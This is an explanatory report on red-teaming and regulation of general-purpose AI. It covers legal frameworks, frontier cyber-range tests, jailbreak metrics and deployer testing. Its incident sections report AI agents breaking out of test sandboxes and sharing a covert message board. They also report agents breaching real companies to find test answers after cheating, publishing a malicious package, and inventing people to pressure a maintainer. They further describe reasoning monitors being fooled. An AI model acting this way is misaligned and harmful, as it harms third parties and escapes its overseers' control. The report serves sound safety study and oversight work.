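# Red-teaming and the regulation of general-purpose AI

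## What is red-teaming, and why do regulators rely on it?

Red-teaming is a way of testing a system by acting as its adversary. In artificial intelligence (AI), testers try to make a model do harm, break its developer's rules, or show a dangerous ability. AI companies began red-teaming language models in the early 2020s as a research exercise. A US presidential order adopted the practice in 2023, and a European law did so in 2024. Companies and governments now rely partly on these tests to decide whether and in what form a new model reaches the public.

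The models at issue are mostly general-purpose AI models, the kind that underlies ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The European Union's 2024 AI Act uses this term. The European Commission's *Article 3* page describes such a model as one that "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into many other products. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, so a frontier model of early 2023 is far from the frontier now.

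An evaluation is any structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what people can make it do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, lists benchmarks among the common kinds. A benchmark gives every model the same fixed set of tasks and scores the results. Red-teamers can instead adapt each attempt to the model they are testing and follow up whatever looks promising. An audit is a formal review of whether an organisation or a system complies with a standard, policy or procedure. An auditor may never query the model, and may instead check whether the company ran the tests it promised in its own policy.

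### A chatbot and a poison

When someone asks a chatbot how to make a poison from things on sale in a garden centre, there are three separate questions to consider. The first is whether the model is capable of producing a recipe that would work. A refusal does not settle this, because a model may refuse to give an answer that it could give. The second is how the model tends to respond when people ask in the ordinary way, which researchers call its propensity. It might refuse, comply, or suggest a poison helpline. The third is what a determined person can make the model do, for example by claiming to be a toxicologist, writing in a language that was rare in the training data, or putting the request in the past tense, as if asking how people used to do it. Bengio and colleagues report that the last two methods have both got past models' safety training.

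A model's ability to help with a harmful task can differ from its willingness to do so. One model may be able to give a working recipe for a poison and refuse every direct request for it, yet comply when the request is rephrased in the past tense. Another may answer at once but get the chemistry wrong, which shows a bad tendency, though the answer would be of little use for making the poison. A developer worried about the ability itself can remove the relevant texts from the training data, and researchers have shown that such filtering can keep a model from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. If the model already has the ability, the developer must rely on safeguards to stop people from using it, such as trained refusals, filters on questions and answers, monitoring, and limits on who gets access.

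Any test of capability also depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out a model's full ability. They may write better prompts, give the model tools such as web search, allow it more computing time or train it further. A tester who asks for the poison once, is refused and concludes that the model can't provide it has tested the model's safeguard, not its ability.

Strictly speaking, red-teaming means testing what people can make a model do. Developers and officials also use the term for expert searches for dangerous abilities, so two reports of "red-teaming" may describe quite different work.

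### From war games to language models

The name "red-teaming" comes from military exercises in which one group plays the enemy, the red side, and looks for weak points in its own army's plans. Computer security specialists adopted the name and the method, and organisations have red teams attack their networks before criminals do. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes this work as a mature trade with decades of experience, formal rules of engagement, and settled procedures for disclosing flaws to the people who can repair them.

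Language models fit this pattern imperfectly. A common software flaw comes from an isolated mistake, such as a badly configured access control, and a small code change often fixes it. Models fail in ways that nobody predicted, the cause is hard to trace, and many of the best-known weaknesses have no known fix. Sinha and colleagues nevertheless want AI red-teaming to become a branch of security work, because attackers target the weakest part of a system, whether that is the model or the ordinary software around it. The two communities have so far worked mostly separately. In a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on security red teams, every AI paper reported an attack on an AI component and none of the security papers did. Opponents of a merger reply that AI systems and conventional software are fundamentally different, and that security's structure is the wrong one to impose while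 AI is changing so fast.

The AI company Anthropic ran one of the early large red-teaming exercises on language models. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 US crowdworkers and asked them to "make the AI behave badly" in open-ended conversation. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers did not define "harmful" and let the workers judge. At the end of the conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The researchers collected 38,961 attacks, about 80 per cent of them from some 50 workers, and used the choices between replies to train a second model to score harmfulness.

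Ganguli and colleagues compared three sizes of model and four levels of protection. Models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types showed no trend with size. The hardest to attack at any size were models that generated sixteen answers and showed only the two least harmful, though these tended to be harmless by being evasive. The study also showed that adversarial tests can expose weaknesses that fixed test questions miss. Prompting a model with sample conversations to be helpful, honest and harmless had seemed effective on fixed questions, but it made no significant difference against people trying to defeat it. The researchers also admitted that they had often been unsure how to proceed, even after reading the literature, and called for shared norms and technical standards.

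A common definition came in 2023 from the leading developers' own industry body. The Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?* describes "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure. The four cases that accompany it have little in common beyond the name:

- Microsoft had more than 20 of its specialists probe the raw GPT-4 model, then more than 50 probe Bing Chat, the product it was building on GPT-4, with safeguards in place. The second group found new risks.
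- OpenAI recruited 41 outside researchers and professionals, in fields from chemistry to law, to examine GPT-4.
- Google DeepMind set one language model to write questions for another and obtained about 500,000 that drew offensive replies.
- Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts, taught them how to get round its model's refusals, and gave them a version without the monitoring on its public products.

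Anthropic used red-teaming to search for capabilities and chose elicitation methods suited to that aim. The company described the state of red-teaming as "more art than science".

### The practice enters the law

In October 2023 President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which officially defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in ...", most often by teams that adopt adversarial methods. The flaws include discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour as well as misuse, so the definition is broader than how the security industry uses the term. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI hacking in the White House's executive order* drew attention to the words "most often", which mean that a test could count as red-teaming without any simulated attack.

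The order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, 270 days to produce guidelines for red-team tests. It also directed the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to make developers of "dual-use foundation models" report their red-team results to the government. These are broad models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Until officials settled on a better criterion, the rule covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for a model trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

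Until NIST's guidelines arrived, developers had to report any tests they had run on four subjects:

- whether the model made biological weapons easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use;
- whether it could discover and exploit software flaws;
- whether it could use software to influence real or virtual events;
- whether it could replicate or spread itself.

In that interim, a company that had not run such tests had no results to hand over. The reporting duty also did not prohibit release, even if the results were alarming.

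President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. His administration later moved partway back towards testing. According to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), officials were alarmed by Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that it was limiting the release of a model, Mythos Preview, because it could find and exploit security flaws in software. The June order relies on the companies' cooperation and expressly states that it does not create any mandatory licensing.

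Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing", the Act's term for red-teaming. Governments elsewhere have mostly only recommended it. Andrew Eichen, a law-firm associate writing for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, found calls for red-teaming in a G7 text and in voluntary codes from Britain and Canada. He also found Chinese rules that require testing without using the term.

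### Why governments took it up

Mature safety-critical industries must often meet numerical reliability thresholds, which give regulators a standard to inspect against. Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. Reading the system's design does not help much either. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) explains that programmers write explicit instructions for ordinary software, whereas a trained model's behaviour comes from a mass of numerical weights that no one wrote and no one can readily interpret. The model has no separate modules that an inspector could approve one at a time.

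A regulator also can't rely on the developer to list everything a model can do. Developers train a model towards a mathematical objective, such as predicting the next word, and cannot always foresee which abilities it will gain, so someone has to test for them. For example, a model may be able to explain how a poison works even though no engineer decided that it should.

Developers hold most of what is known about their models. They know what data went into a model, what safety problems arose during development and how it performed on internal tests, and they keep much of this private, sometimes for good commercial or security reasons. Outsiders cannot repeat the work because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Testing solves part of this problem because a tester with access to the model can learn something about its behaviour without learning how the company made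 it.

Bengio and colleagues doubt that existing liability law suits general-purpose AI, since harms are hard to trace to a design choice and responsibility is spread among developers, application builders and users. Leaving the matter to the courts would also mean waiting for people to be harmed. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose maker took shortcuts to keep pace with competitors and put pressure on inspectors; two crashes killed 346 people. According to Eichen, red-teaming appeals to officials because a government that cannot write a numerical standard can still list the outcomes it fears and have independent testers look for them, much as regulators already do in health care and with autonomous vehicles.

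The argument for relying on red-teaming is largely that regulators have nothing better. It shows that they need evidence of how models behave, but not how much a red team's failure to find a flaw should reassure them. Testing is necessary because the models are learned, but for the same reason, checking them case by case gives little assurance that the cases cover everything.

### Two meanings of "systemic"

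Article 3 of the EU's AI Act ties systemic risk to a model's "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and to effects that can spread at scale through the products that depend on the model. Examples in Recital 110 include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health, and damage to democratic processes.

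Systemic safety research studies the world around the model. Hendrycks and colleagues used the phrase in 2021 for work that applies machine learning to hazards in a system's surroundings, such as detecting intruders in a network or improving the forecasts that political leaders rely on. They drew a comparison with nuclear weapons, a reliable technology that Cold War misunderstandings made very unsafe. The British government uses the phrase more broadly. The AI Safety Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* contrasts evaluations of how much a model could support a cyberattack with research into how vulnerable critical infrastructure is to such attacks and how to reduce that vulnerability. In the poison example, a red team tests the chatbot, while a systemic safety researcher might ask whether shops notice odd purchases and whether hospitals stock the antidote.

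Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" in another sense, to mean effects on jobs and human autonomy. They class help with biological weapons as malicious use, although it could well be a systemic risk under the EU definition.

### From a test to an outside check

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a government body that tests frontier models. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. The AI Office, within the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. Among the independent evaluators, METR, a US nonprofit, measures what AI agents can accomplish on their own, and Apollo Research looks for deception and hidden aims. SecureBio specialises in biological risks and Irregular in hacking.

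In 2025, several companies tested new models before release to see whether they could help novices develop biological weapons. The companies could not rule out meaningful help from the evidence they had, and they decided to release the models with additional safeguards. Companies usually work in this order, testing a model and then using the evidence to decide what to do. The remaining step is for someone outside the company to check whether the decision was sound. According to Bengio and colleagues, as of February 2026 there was no established mechanism for doing that before a release.

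## How is a frontier model red-teamed?

On December 1, 2026, AISI published a test in which two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into a simulated company network called Zero Energy in every run that finished. The meaning of that result depends on what AISI put in the network, which versions of the models it used and how long it let them try. Every red-teaming exercise on a frontier model involves choices like these. Testers make them in a fairly regular order, starting when they write down the threat and ending when they publish an account of the test.

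### Writing the threat scenario

The testers first decide who the attacker is and what its goal is. In Zero Energy, the model itself was the attacker, working without human help, and the victim was a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network in three separately administered parts, one of them for research. The network's protections included encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and software that monitors each machine for malicious activity. The model started on a computer that could reach the network, but it had no account there. It had to take control of the research division's Windows machines and prove it had done so by recovering a scrambled copy of the administrator's password.

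Security specialists call a practice network of this kind a cyber range. AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, was simpler. Its designers had arranged weaknesses in a chain of 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. A chain of known steps lets testers give partial credit to a model that gets halfway, but it also guarantees a way in, which a real attacker can't count on. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. Once the best models can finish a range, testers can no longer use it to tell which of them is stronger.

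Zero Energy has no planted route. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the work took five months. Without a planted route, failure is hard to interpret. If every model had failed, AISI could not have said whether the models were too weak or the network had no way in. Once the Astra models got through, AISI knew that a route existed and could attribute the failures of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to that model's limits.

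A scenario can also be too narrow. Recovering one password shows that a model can get into a system and take control, but not that it could steal files unnoticed or keep its access for a month. The choice of attacker matters as much as the choice of goal. When companies tested their models for help with biological weapons in 2025, they were testing how much the models could help novices. Tests with trained virologists would have measured something different, because virologists already know much of the material.

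### Choosing the version of the model

A developer can give red-teamers the same model in several forms. The public version usually comes with classifiers, separate programs that read requests and replies and block prohibited ones. The developer can switch these off but keep the training that makes the model refuse. It can also supply a "helpful-only" version, which lacks that training too. In the tests described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models had no classifiers or misuse monitoring but kept their safety training.

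AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, with its cyber safeguards off. Testing without safeguards is the right way to find out what a model can do, but, as AISI said, it is not a good way to predict what a member of the public could get from the product.

The gap between the two can be very large. After an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, described below, the company built a test to measure how often a model attacks the computer systems around it while working on hacking problems. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A report that gives only the model's name therefore leaves out much of what determined the result. A developer may also keep training a model after outsiders have tested it, so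 the version released to the public may behave differently.

### Bringing out the model's full ability

The next step is elicitation. In Zero Energy, AISI gave the models an objective and no hints about how to reach it. Zorz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours, cost $168 and used 73.1 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

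If AISI had stopped every run after ten hours, it would have recorded a failure in at least half of each model's runs, and a reader might have concluded that the network was fairly safe. A low spending cap would have had the same effect. AISI's results may still understate what the models can do, as it acknowledged that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve their performance.

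Elicitation can also mean giving a model tools a real attacker would have, including access to the open internet. AISI did this in an earlier test in July 2026, with unexpected consequences.

### What happened in Zero Energy

GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. To attack the hardened services, the two newer models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges and said the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating of both models' cyber abilities.

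The conditions favoured the models in several ways. The network ran automated protection but had no security staff, and no person or AI system responded during an attack that typically lasted most of a day or longer. AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections that worked badly inside a simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The company also kept everything on its own premises, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services. Finally, a wrong router setting let the models reach protected internal services directly from their starting machine, although AISI had meant them to break into the outward-facing computers first.

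Because of the router error, nobody knows whether the models would have got through that outer layer. They still had to defeat hardened services inside it, so the error shortened the attack but does not fully account for its success. The absence of defenders is a more serious limitation. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, one of OpenAI's outside testing partners, compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol. Average success rose from 94 to 100 per cent in simulated network attacks and from 85 to 100 per cent in finding and exploiting software flaws. It rose only from 51 to 52 per cent in evasion, the skill that matters most when someone is watching. Zero Energy therefore did little to test evasion, where GPT-6 Astra had improved least.

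Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", although the same model got into AISI's hardened network every time it finished a run. Both findings can be true, because testers have no common standard for what counts as hardened. Zero Energy lacked some protections that a well-run company would have.

### Attacking the safeguards

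After testers measure a model's abilities with its safeguards off, they turn the safeguards on and try to defeat them. A jailbreak is a request meant to bypass a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak is a single method that works on many different harmful requests. A useful report gives the outcome along with how many hours skilled testers spent, how many attempts they made and whether any jailbreak they found was universal, because otherwise a model that took an afternoon to jailbreak looks the same as one that took a month.

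OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every request not refused counts as a successful attack, the attack success rate fell from 41 to 8.5 per cent. That is a large improvement on these tests, but it does not show how long a determined person would need to find a request that gets through, or whether the remaining 8.5 per cent share a method. The tests are also OpenAI's own, and an outside team might choose harder ones.

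OpenAI also had people inside and outside the company look for new jailbreaks, and it retested Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. Retesting shows whether earlier fixes still work, but it can't reveal new weaknesses, and a model that passes every old test may have learned to resist only those attacks.

The account a tester uses also affects the result. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to users it assesses as higher-risk and monitors more of the context around their requests. Testers who send single requests from a fresh account never encounter those protections, so their results may make the whole system look weaker than it is. If OpenAI has already marked a tester's account as suspicious, the stricter protections apply and the tester learns little about what a new attacker would face.

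### Looking for problems that nobody listed

A scenario covers only the dangers that its writers thought of, so testers also need time to explore. They may let experts probe the model however they choose, or read its working and look for anything odd. In February 2026, Anthropic's staff noticed that Mythos Preview was leaving notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. An automatic check of whether the code worked would not have revealed this habit. As Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains, the habit had spread from training tasks that did mention a reviewer. The company went back to a copy of the model from before the habit appeared and discarded three days of training.

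Open-ended searching is hard to plan, and its results are even harder to compare between models, because different testers look in different places. A team that skips it will get results that are easier to compare, but they will cover only the dangers the team had already thought of.

### Measuring uplift

None of these steps shows how much a model adds to what people could do without it. A chatbot may correctly explain how to grow a microbe, but a textbook can too. To measure this added ability, called uplift, researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups and give both the same task. One group has ordinary resources such as web search, and the other has those resources plus the model. Graders who don't know which group each person was in score the work, and the difference between the groups' scores is the uplift.

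In biology, researchers can't ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen, so they can either set a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills or ask for a written plan and have experts grade it. Written plans are cheaper, but they don't test the practical skill on which many experiments fail, so a high score may overstate the danger. The comparison group, which works without the model, matters just as much. If its members have no web search, the study will count information that anyone could look up as help from the model. If the volunteers with the model have never learned to use it well, the study will understate how much it would help a practised user.

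Small groups also make the results harder to interpret. If four of 40 people succeed with web search and eight of 40 succeed with the model, the success rate has doubled, but a few unusually able volunteers could account for the difference.

Studies with people are slow, and models change quickly. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* concerns capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. RAND gave human participants up to eight hours and the help of leading chatbots from August 2025. The harder challenges remained very difficult for novices and technical people, including some with security backgrounds. RAND now reports that users without cyber expertise can solve all of them with AI agents, which carry out the work instead of giving advice. The chatbot results alone would therefore lead readers to badly underestimate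 what a novice can do today. RAND also notes that AI may be helping defenders, which tests of attack alone don't measure.

AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker. This omission may matter less for hacking than it once did, because anyone who can start an agent gets most of its ability. Making a biological weapon still requires someone to obtain and handle materials, so testing the model alone is a much weaker measure of the danger than it is for hacking.

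### Writing up the results

AISI's report on Zero Energy gives the details readers need to judge it, including the unfinished run, the disabled protections and the router error. If it had left out the router error, readers would have credited the models with getting past a defence they never faced. Nobody could have told whether the new models were unusually strong or the network unusually weak if the report had omitted GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers have good reason to withhold some details, mainly working attack methods and information about victims, but neither is needed to explain how the test worked.

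### When the tests did harm

In July 2026, several organisations discovered that models had been attacking real computer systems during tests. In the first case to become public, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems, on several models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated". The models worked in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, but could install software through an internal service that had internet access.

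Agents in earlier training runs had found flaws in that service. They used the service to reach the internet and as a message board, where agents that should have worked alone shared what they had learned. One team at OpenAI saw signs of this in late May, but the managers who dealt with an outage of the service in early July did not know how significant the board was. They had the service rebuilt, which happened to erase the board, and the hacking tests resumed. By July 8 the agents had restored both the board and their internet access.

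Over the following days the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to the test. ExploitGym included 198 problems that no OpenAI model had solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the problems that agents discussed on the board. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answers by cheating, but they kept going because they had read the published version of the test and concluded that the grader would also check their method. OpenAI's grader did not check it, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

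Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. OpenAI's security staff noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and connected it to the intrusion the next day. The company already had software that monitors a model's written reasoning, but had not applied it to these tests. It later calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems.

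OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents, all in test environments that belonged to Irregular. A search that had missed some transcripts hid a fourth until August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In all four incidents the prompt told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open:

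- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
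- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, after it had been unable to abort its task.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had also attacked a real website from a misconfigured Irregular environment. Meta reported a similar case, in which one of its models hacked another company after a testing partner made a mistake, according to the Cybersecurity Docket newsletter item *Meta*.

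AISI's incident was different because AISI had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

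### Were the tests or the models at fault?

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. The models had wrongly been told that nothing they could reach was real, and their assignment was to break into systems. Anthropic revised that view in September, after its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and varied the evidence that the systems were real. Clearer evidence made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped the attack only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned selectively in favour of continuing, and admitted that it should not have relied so heavily on the model's own account of what it believed.

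Results for the other models were mixed. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission to attack. It attacked much less often when the researchers added signs that it lacked permission. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it continued in most of the reruns. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that the situation was simulated, which in this case was true, so their figure may be a poor guide to how they would behave outside a test.

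Both explanations are partly right. A properly closed network would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, as the company says. The models would also have done no damage, even on the open network, if they had stopped at the first good evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of behaviour this serious because nobody had thought to test the models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about what was real.

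### New rules for testing

The three organisations that published detailed accounts changed their procedures in similar ways. Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, and resumed them after asking every partner that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to new practices. The main changes were these:

- Anthropic now expects hacking tests to run without internet access by default, and testers must verify this before each evaluation. AISI requires a specific justification for internet access, which it used to allow in its cyber ranges as standard practice.
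- Before a test, Anthropic's partners should have the model try to escape from the sandbox under close supervision, and report any way out that it finds.
- Anthropic and AISI check that each problem has a permitted solution, since agents facing an impossible task are more likely to look for an answer elsewhere.
- Anthropic's prompts must state which systems the model may attack. They should instruct it not to use the internet, instead of asserting that there is no connection, because that assertion may turn out to be false.
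- All three organisations are adding monitoring during the test itself. At OpenAI, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and must otherwise pause the activity.

These rules may make some results less realistic. A criminal has internet access and no list of forbidden targets, so testing a model in a sealed network may understate what a criminal could do with it. AISI is trying to keep tests realistic with finer controls that allow some connections and block others. Checks before a run can also miss mistakes. AISI had announced its new procedures by early August, but the wrong router setting still got into Zero Energy in November. There it gave the models a head start inside the range but did not let them out of it.

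Monitoring also has weaknesses. Anthropic tested its monitors on records of the incidents, and the new ones that can block an action as it happens reliably caught the behaviour. Another set, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case. The model had written so often that its surroundings were simulated that these monitors treated the claim as true.

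## How are AI systems below the frontier red-teamed?

Most organisations that offer AI to the public have never trained a frontier model. A bank, a school or a dating app usually builds its product on a general-purpose model that another company trained. The organisation that puts the product to use, called the deployer, writes the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, chooses the filters and decides who may log in. Its testers need to know whether the product will harm the people who use it or the people it makes decisions about, but they rarely need to know whether the model could break into a hardened network.

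A model's developer can't determine in advance what harm the model will cause, because that depends on the setting. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed an engineer who works on an AI system for psychological therapy. The company had brought in psychologists, and their questionnaires were sound. But people who received the questionnaires from a chatbot were often confused or dissatisfied, and long ones could make some of them anxious. Although the psychologists understood therapy, these problems only became apparent when people used the system.

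Deployers also have far fewer resources. AISI and SpecterOps took five months to build the Zero Energy network, whereas one of the red teams that Ren and colleagues describe consisted of four part-time interns.

### Testing a chatbot for children

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires social media and search services to assess the risk that users will meet illegal content, or content harmful to children, including through the AI features they add. To find out whether red-teaming could help, Ofcom, the regulator, interviewed experts, talked to firms and joined in real exercises. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), its report, describes four stages: choosing a team and an objective, writing attacking prompts and entering them, analysing which ones produced harmful output, then acting on the findings and perhaps publishing them.

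In Ofcom's example, a social media platform is adding a chatbot that generates images and audio and that children will probably use. The testers want to know whether it will produce pornography. They look up past incidents with similar chatbots, ask civil society groups how children tend to come across such material, and write prompts that follow the same routes. If a deliberate misspelling gets past the filter, the platform can add it to the list of prohibited prompts that same day without retraining the model, but this stops only the spellings that someone thought to try.

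One person can run a red-teaming exercise that covers a few harms, and Ofcom believes that most firms, even small ones, could do useful red-teaming within their budget. Ofcom had limited evidence for this, since in the same paper it asks readers how smaller services could best red-team and says it needs to learn more about the costs. Video and audio take longer to review than text. Inexperienced reviewers may miss or misjudge harmful output, and the software some teams use to check output also makes mistakes.

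Ofcom advises firms to define the harm before they start red-teaming, decide how they will measure it, and keep the option of cancelling the launch. This advice is not binding. Ofcom said only that it might later recommend red-teaming in its codes of practice.

### Images that testers may not make

Testing whether an image generator can produce child sexual abuse material is difficult because making or possessing such material is a crime in Britain, so a tester who succeeds risks prosecution. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) explains that developers were liable even if they created the images for safety testing, so the authorities could act only after someone had made and shared them. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove such material, counted five images of children aged two or under in 2024 and 92 in 2025.

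In November 2025 the UK government proposed a legal defence for "authorised testers", who could examine a model before its release (BBC, *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*). The likely candidates included AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, extended the proposal to extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent (*Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, 2025). He told the House of Lords that authorisation would come with rigorous conditions (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

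The bill became law on April 29, 2026, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The Act also creates an offence of making or possessing a tool designed to generate child abuse images, with a prison sentence of up to five years. It provides defences for staff of Ofcom and the intelligence agencies. Ministers can permit other organisations to hold such a generator for an appropriate purpose, such as testing what it can do, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. In August 2026 the official text still marked the offence as not in force. The testing defence permits tests but does not require developers to find out what their models can produce.

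The European Union has approached the same problem by banning products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, prohibits the sale of AI systems intended to generate child abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a system with an innocent purpose if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. It applies from December 2, 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

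The safeguards must "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images, which is hard to demonstrate without trying to get round the safeguards. Under the regulation's preamble, red-teaming for child abuse material is a legitimate way to check compliance, subject to the defences available in national law. A tester's legal position may therefore differ between member states.

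### China's question banks

Unlike Ofcom, Chinese regulators have set specific numbers for the test. The current national standard is the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in force since November 1, 2025. It is aimed mainly at generative AI services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and it supports their registration with the authorities.

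The standard lists 31 risks. They include incitement to subvert state power, eight named kinds of discrimination, breaches of privacy and copyright, and, for sensitive services such as medical information, seriously inaccurate answers. The assessment uses three banks of questions, which the assessors should update at least once a month:

| What the questions test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
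|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are free of all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% free of them |
| Whether the model refuses when it should | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether the model answers when it should | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

For the first test, human reviewers check one sample and software checks another, and the model must reach 90 per cent on both. The standard's main requirements include only the 90 per cent figure, and the other numbers come from an appendix of reference methods.

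The third question bank stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. It contains questions about China's political system, history, culture and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health. A cautious company might prefer its model to refuse these questions, but the standard requires the model to answer them.

A pass mark of 90 per cent allows 100 bad answers in a sample of 1,000. The mark applies to the model's output before filtering, so users of the finished service may see fewer bad answers. The standard separately requires companies to screen what users type. The mark is also an average over all the risks, a weakness that filters do not fix. The bank needs only 50 questions on each of the political and discrimination risks, or 2.5 per cent of a 2,000-question bank. If the sample has the same proportions as the bank, a model could give a bad answer to every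 question on four of those risks and still pass, provided that it made no other mistakes.

This procedure is closer to a benchmark than to red-teaming, because the testers do not adapt their questions to the model's answers. Unlike with an ordinary benchmark, companies can build their own question banks, so one company's score of 95 per cent may have been easier to get than another's 91 per cent.

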